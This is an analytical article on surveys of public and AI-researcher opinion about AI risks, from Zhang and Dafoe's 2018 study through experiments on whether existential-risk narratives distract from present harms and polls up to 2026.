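| Autonomous vehicles | 2.58 | 2.56 |
| Critical AI systems failure | 2.57 | 2.47 |
| Data privacy | 2.55 | 2.62 |
| Surveillance | 2.53 | 2.56 |
| Value alignment | 2.35 | 2.55 |
| Hiring bias | 2.18 | 2.54 |
| US-China competition (public: arms race) | 1.77 | 2.52 |

Critical AI systems failure came third among researchers and last among the public, but researchers scored it only 0.10 points higher. That gap is less than twice its standard error, so chance could have produced it. The ranks are therefore only weak support for Zhang's remark on the podcast that experts think about such failures much more than ordinary people do. On value alignment, the gap is twice as large, about three standard errors, and researchers considered the problem less important than the public did.

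The two groups also answered under different conditions. Researchers rated each item on a list using a slider in tenths of a point, while members of the public chose one of four options and also estimated how likely each challenge was. The researchers came from many countries, and 91% were men. Zhang and colleagues point out that the low score for US-China competition may partly reflect the wording, because someone can take that risk seriously without believing that "careful management" by companies and governments would help.

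The ratings by AI researchers don't settle the dispute between the camps. Researchers put one form of discrimination first and another second to last. They put the item about mass death third and the one about alignment with human values tenth.

The ratings also give little support to the right-hand side of Zhang's U. Researchers rated ten of the 13 challenges lower than the public did, and their average across the list was about 2.40, compared with the public's 2.54. The moderator's remark is better supported if "aligned" means having similar priorities, since both groups put privacy, surveillance and autonomous vehicles among their five most important challenges.

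The public and researchers disagreed much more about whom to trust. On a scale from 0 to 3, the public rated the US military 1.56, while researchers working in the United States rated it about 0.7. Researchers trusted the United Nations more than the public did (1.74 against 1.06). They also appear to have trusted tech companies less (0.98 against 1.33), but Zhang and colleagues calculated the researchers' figure by averaging ratings of ten named firms, three of them Chinese, while the public had rated tech companies in general as well as individual firms. Researchers trusted Google and Microsoft slightly more than the public did. Both groups trusted Facebook least of the American companies.

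### The survey in the dispute between the camps

Someone focused on present harms could have used the public's low ranking of critical AI systems failure as an argument against those focused on catastrophic risks. Zhang came closest to that argument in her brief for the Brookings Institution, where she used the survey to direct attention to facial recognition, social media and weapons. But she did not claim that this attention should come at the expense of work on catastrophe. She also did not tell effective altruists that public concern about AI was a reason to spend less on present harms.

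AI Impacts, a group closer to the second camp, studies the long-term future of AI. Its overview of polling, *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022, revised until January 2024), lists value alignment and critical AI systems failure as problems that Americans did not see as priorities, a conclusion that did not help its own cause. That reading is fair for critical failure but too harsh for value alignment, which ranked sixth of 13 on importance and seventh once likelihood is counted. The group later cited the 2019 survey's findings on privacy, surveillance and cyber attacks in a post called *The public supports regulating AI for safety*, though a person can want protection from surveillance without having an opinion on whether AI might escape human control.

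Two papers from these years tried to end the dispute, mainly by conceptual argument. In 2020 Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argued that the terms "near-term" and "long-term" combine several separate questions, among them how advanced the technology is, how certain its effects are and how extreme they might be. One of the survey's items, critical AI systems failure, does not fit neatly into either category, because it combines an extreme outcome with a ten-year horizon and with settings where AI was already in use, such as power grids and hospitals.

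Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed in 2021 that the camps seek what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people support the same measure for different reasons. Sunstein's idea requires a specific measure, such as an audit or a ban, so the 82% does not show an agreement of that kind among the public.

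## What surveys and experiments have found since 2023

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of human extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. According to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center also called it crucial to address the harm AI was already doing.

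In a June editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, Nature's editors argued that the image of an all-powerful machine spurs countries to compete, which brings tech firms investment and weakens the case for regulating them. They also complained that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Amba Kak, director of the AI Now Institute, told Nature that the industry's open letters were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert".

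An opinion poll cannot test these objections, because they concern governments, investors and access to the debate. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical paper, states that the distraction argument must show both that talk of extinction causes the effects critics blame on it, such as hype and investment, and that those effects draw attention away from present harms. The paper suggests that ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022, is a simpler explanation for the investment. But it grants that warnings could distract somewhat if they concerned only future systems and explicitly played down current harms.

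### How each camp used polls

The Center for AI Safety said its statement affirmed "growing public sentiment" and cited a poll in which 61% of Americans believed AI threatened humanity's future, though a single poll can't show growth. Days later Rethink Priorities, a research group close to effective altruism, asked 2,407 US adults about the statement and estimated that 59% of the population agreed with it and 26% disagreed. It also asked respondents for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The mean answer was 26%, the median was 15% and the most common was about 1%, so the public can appear alarmed or relaxed depending on which statistic is reported.

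The AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI* announced the think tank's launch and the results of a survey it had commissioned from YouGov, which polled 1,001 voters in July 2023. The institute described its core mission as demonstrating that the public has valid concerns about AI and wants regulation, which presupposes what its polls would find. In the survey, 76% thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, and 82% did not trust tech executives to regulate AI. The release gives the share who thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe as 83% in one place and 86% in another.

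Public distrust of the industry was just as useful to people focused on present harms. Sarah Myers West, then managing director of the AI Now Institute, thought the distrust was justified after a decade of crises caused by technology, and argued that lawmakers therefore should not rely on companies to regulate themselves. She noted that OpenAI asked for rules on artificial general intelligence or on models above some threshold, which would exempt everything it already sold. The AI Policy Institute wanted rules mainly to prevent catastrophe. Distrust of executives supports either program because it doesn't indicate which harm the rules should address.

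Neither the Center for AI Safety nor the AI Policy Institute cited the 2019 survey in its announcement. Both had newer figures more directly about extinction. AI Impacts kept the survey on its list of polls, and Zhang and Dafoe used it as a baseline.

### Careful management, asked again

In 2019 GovAI announced plans for larger surveys in Europe, China and elsewhere. The European part followed in early 2023, when Zhang, Dafoe and six others surveyed 4,000 people in the US and 9,350 in ten European countries. *Preliminary Survey Results*, published that April by Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues, reported how many people agreed that AI is a technology that requires careful management. The statement and answer options were the same as in the original survey, and YouGov again supplied the American sample. In the US, 91% agreed, compared with 83% in 2018 by the paper's calculation. In Europe,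 92% agreed.

Most of the American increase came from people who previously had no opinion. The share answering "don't know" fell by six points, while the share who disagreed fell from 5% to 3% in AI Impacts' listing. Among people who took a position, agreement therefore rose only from about 94% to 97%. The share who "totally" agreed rose much more, from 52% to 71%, and excluding the undecided hardly reduces that rise.

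Dreksler and colleagues acknowledge that the survey item's wording encourages agreement, but argue that a change in responses is informative when the wording stays the same. That argument works for the US but less well for Europe, where the 2017 question covered robots as well as AI. The American interviews ended on February 8, 2023, after the release of ChatGPT but months before the extinction statement, so the extinction statement can't explain the rise.

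Zhang also helped survey about 500 local elected officials in each of 2022 and 2023, asking the more demanding question of whether the government should regulate AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that the share who thought it should rose from 56% to 74% overall and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. The officials' concerns resembled the public's in 2018. 83% expected AI to increase surveillance and 80% favored stricter data privacy rules, but only 52% favored auditing hiring systems for bias.

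### A test of the distraction hypothesis

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the hypothesis directly in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

One group in each experiment read five headlines, with opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate dangers, a third read about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in style would not affect the answers. In the first and third experiments, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second and third, they rated how likely the outcomes were within ten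 years and how large their impact would be.

The table shows how much the existential headlines changed the ratings. An asterisk marks a result that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests they ran.

| Rating | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | +0.12 |
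| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people take existential risk more seriously. Only one of the six figures for immediate harm shows a decrease, of 0.42 points for impact in the second experiment. This decrease narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment (p = 0.051). The larger third experiment did not reproduce it, but included no Britons.

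The measurement was fairly precise, so the failure to find a drop is informative. The p-values for the third experiment imply that a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale, in either likelihood or impact, is unlikely. This is good evidence against the distraction hypothesis for the beliefs of individual readers, at least in the US.

Hoes and Gilardi also conclude that people are much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones. Their participants rated immediate harms as more likely, but rated the two about equal in impact. Zhang and Dafoe's respondents showed a similar pattern in 2018, when their ratings of importance barely varied and likelihood determined the ranking.

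Some people who worry about extinction thought the experiments settled the matter. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* said that the distraction claim "simply is not true". In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said more cautiously that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems.

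That caution is justified, because the participants read five headlines and answered straight away. They could rate every danger highly without having to choose between them. Foundations have limited money, legislative committees have limited hearings, and newspapers have limited reporters, so warnings of extinction could take money or time from work on discrimination even if no reader became less concerned about it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, likewise treats the experiments as evidence about individuals that doesn't settle the effect on funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

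What governments did in late 2023 doesn't settle the question either, because nobody knows what they would have done without the warnings. President Biden's executive order on AI that October dealt with bias, fraud and privacy as well as the safety of advanced models, whereas the summit the British government held days later concentrated on extreme risks.

### Belief and action

In April 2023, Rethink Priorities estimated that 72% of US adults worried only a little or not at all in their daily lives about AI's negative effects, though many expressed concern when pollsters asked about specific threats.

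*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) tested which messages Americans thought would make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In October 2025, 1,063 people compared 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, they picked the most and least compelling of four messages. Jobs came first and children second. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last. People aged 18 to 24 ranked existential risk higher, but still only fourth.

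This does not contradict the finding that extinction headlines raise concern, because Hoes and Gilardi measured whether a message changed beliefs, while Trippenbach and colleagues measured which message people preferred. Forced choices also show only relative appeal, so the winning message might persuade very few people, and the losing one might still persuade some. With three messages per theme, a single badly written one can lower the average, as happened with mental health.

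The researchers also did not count petitions or calls to Congress. People in their focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain, which is a reason to doubt the winning theme. The theme of weapons of mass destruction did well, which suggests that large-scale death is not what puts people off. This fits the view of Trippenbach and colleagues, who think extinction by AI is too abstract and too far from anyone's experience.

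They write as members of the AI safety community who were themselves moved by warnings of mortal danger. They advise that community to campaign on jobs and children, hoping to create demand for policies that also reduce catastrophic risk. If campaigners followed this advice, concern about present harms would help efforts to reduce catastrophic risk, roughly the reverse of what critics of doomsday talk feared.

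### From 12% to 73%

By September 2026, most Americans thought AI was developing too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organization NORC. In the poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. About eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers, and about as many wanted it to prioritize keeping AI under human control. As in 2018, respondents did not have to choose between the two.

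*AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reported that 49% of respondents called the pace too fast in 2023, while 19% were uncertain. Among people who gave an opinion, the share rose from about 60% in that survey to 66% in the AP-NORC poll, a smaller rise than appears when uncertain respondents are included.

The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. The table shows why the 73% cannot be compared with the 12% who chose "extremely bad, possibly human extinction" in 2018 to conclude that fear has grown sixfold.

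| Poll | What it asked | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Dafoe, June 2018 | Which of five long-run outcomes high-level machine intelligence would have | 12% chose the worst |
| YouGov, spring 2023 | How concerned people were that AI might end the human race | 46% somewhat or very |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | The single most likely cause of human extinction | 4% chose AI |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | How likely AI was to cause extinction within 50 years | 22% at least moderately |
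| AI Policy Institute, July 2023 | Whether AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence | 76% yes |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | How concerned people were that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% somewhat or very |

Over a few months in 2023, the figure ranged from 4% to 76% depending on the question. The 4% is low because respondents had to pick one cause, and 42% picked nuclear war. Someone could be very worried about AI and still consider nuclear war more likely. The 76% is high because respondents only had to say whether AI *could eventually* be a threat. If the trend started from that 76%, fear would appear to have fallen slightly by 2026.

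Someone who expects advanced AI to turn out well but sees a one-in-ten chance that it kills everyone could have been outside the 12% in 2018 and among the 73% in 2026 without changing their mind. The 2018 question also asked people to imagine that high-level machine intelligence already existed, and it did not offer degrees of concern as answers.

Repeated polling by one firm is a better guide. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Concern has risen, but much less than sixfold, and liberals and conservatives now differ far more than they did in 2023. News probably contributed to the high figures that September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) says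 another poll that month followed warnings from industry figures.

### Forecasts of high-level machine intelligence

In 2018 the public thought the chance of high-level machine intelligence existing by 2028 was slightly better than even. Researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues in 2016 did not expect even odds until 2061. Researchers have since moved toward the public's view. When Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in late 2023, the combined forecast for even odds was 2047. Almost all of that 14-year shift had come since their previous survey in 2022. Three more years of rapid progress have followed, so the 2047 date probably overstates the remaining gap between researchers and the public.

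Researchers' answers also depend on the wording. In the 2023 survey, they put the odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people at 50% by 2047, but they didn't give the same odds of machines being able to take over every occupation until 2116. Since an occupation consists of tasks, the two dates should be close together.

The public's 2018 answer for 2028 was near the middle of the scale, so it may have reflected uncertainty more than foresight. The narrower gap therefore does not show that the public knew something researchers had missed.
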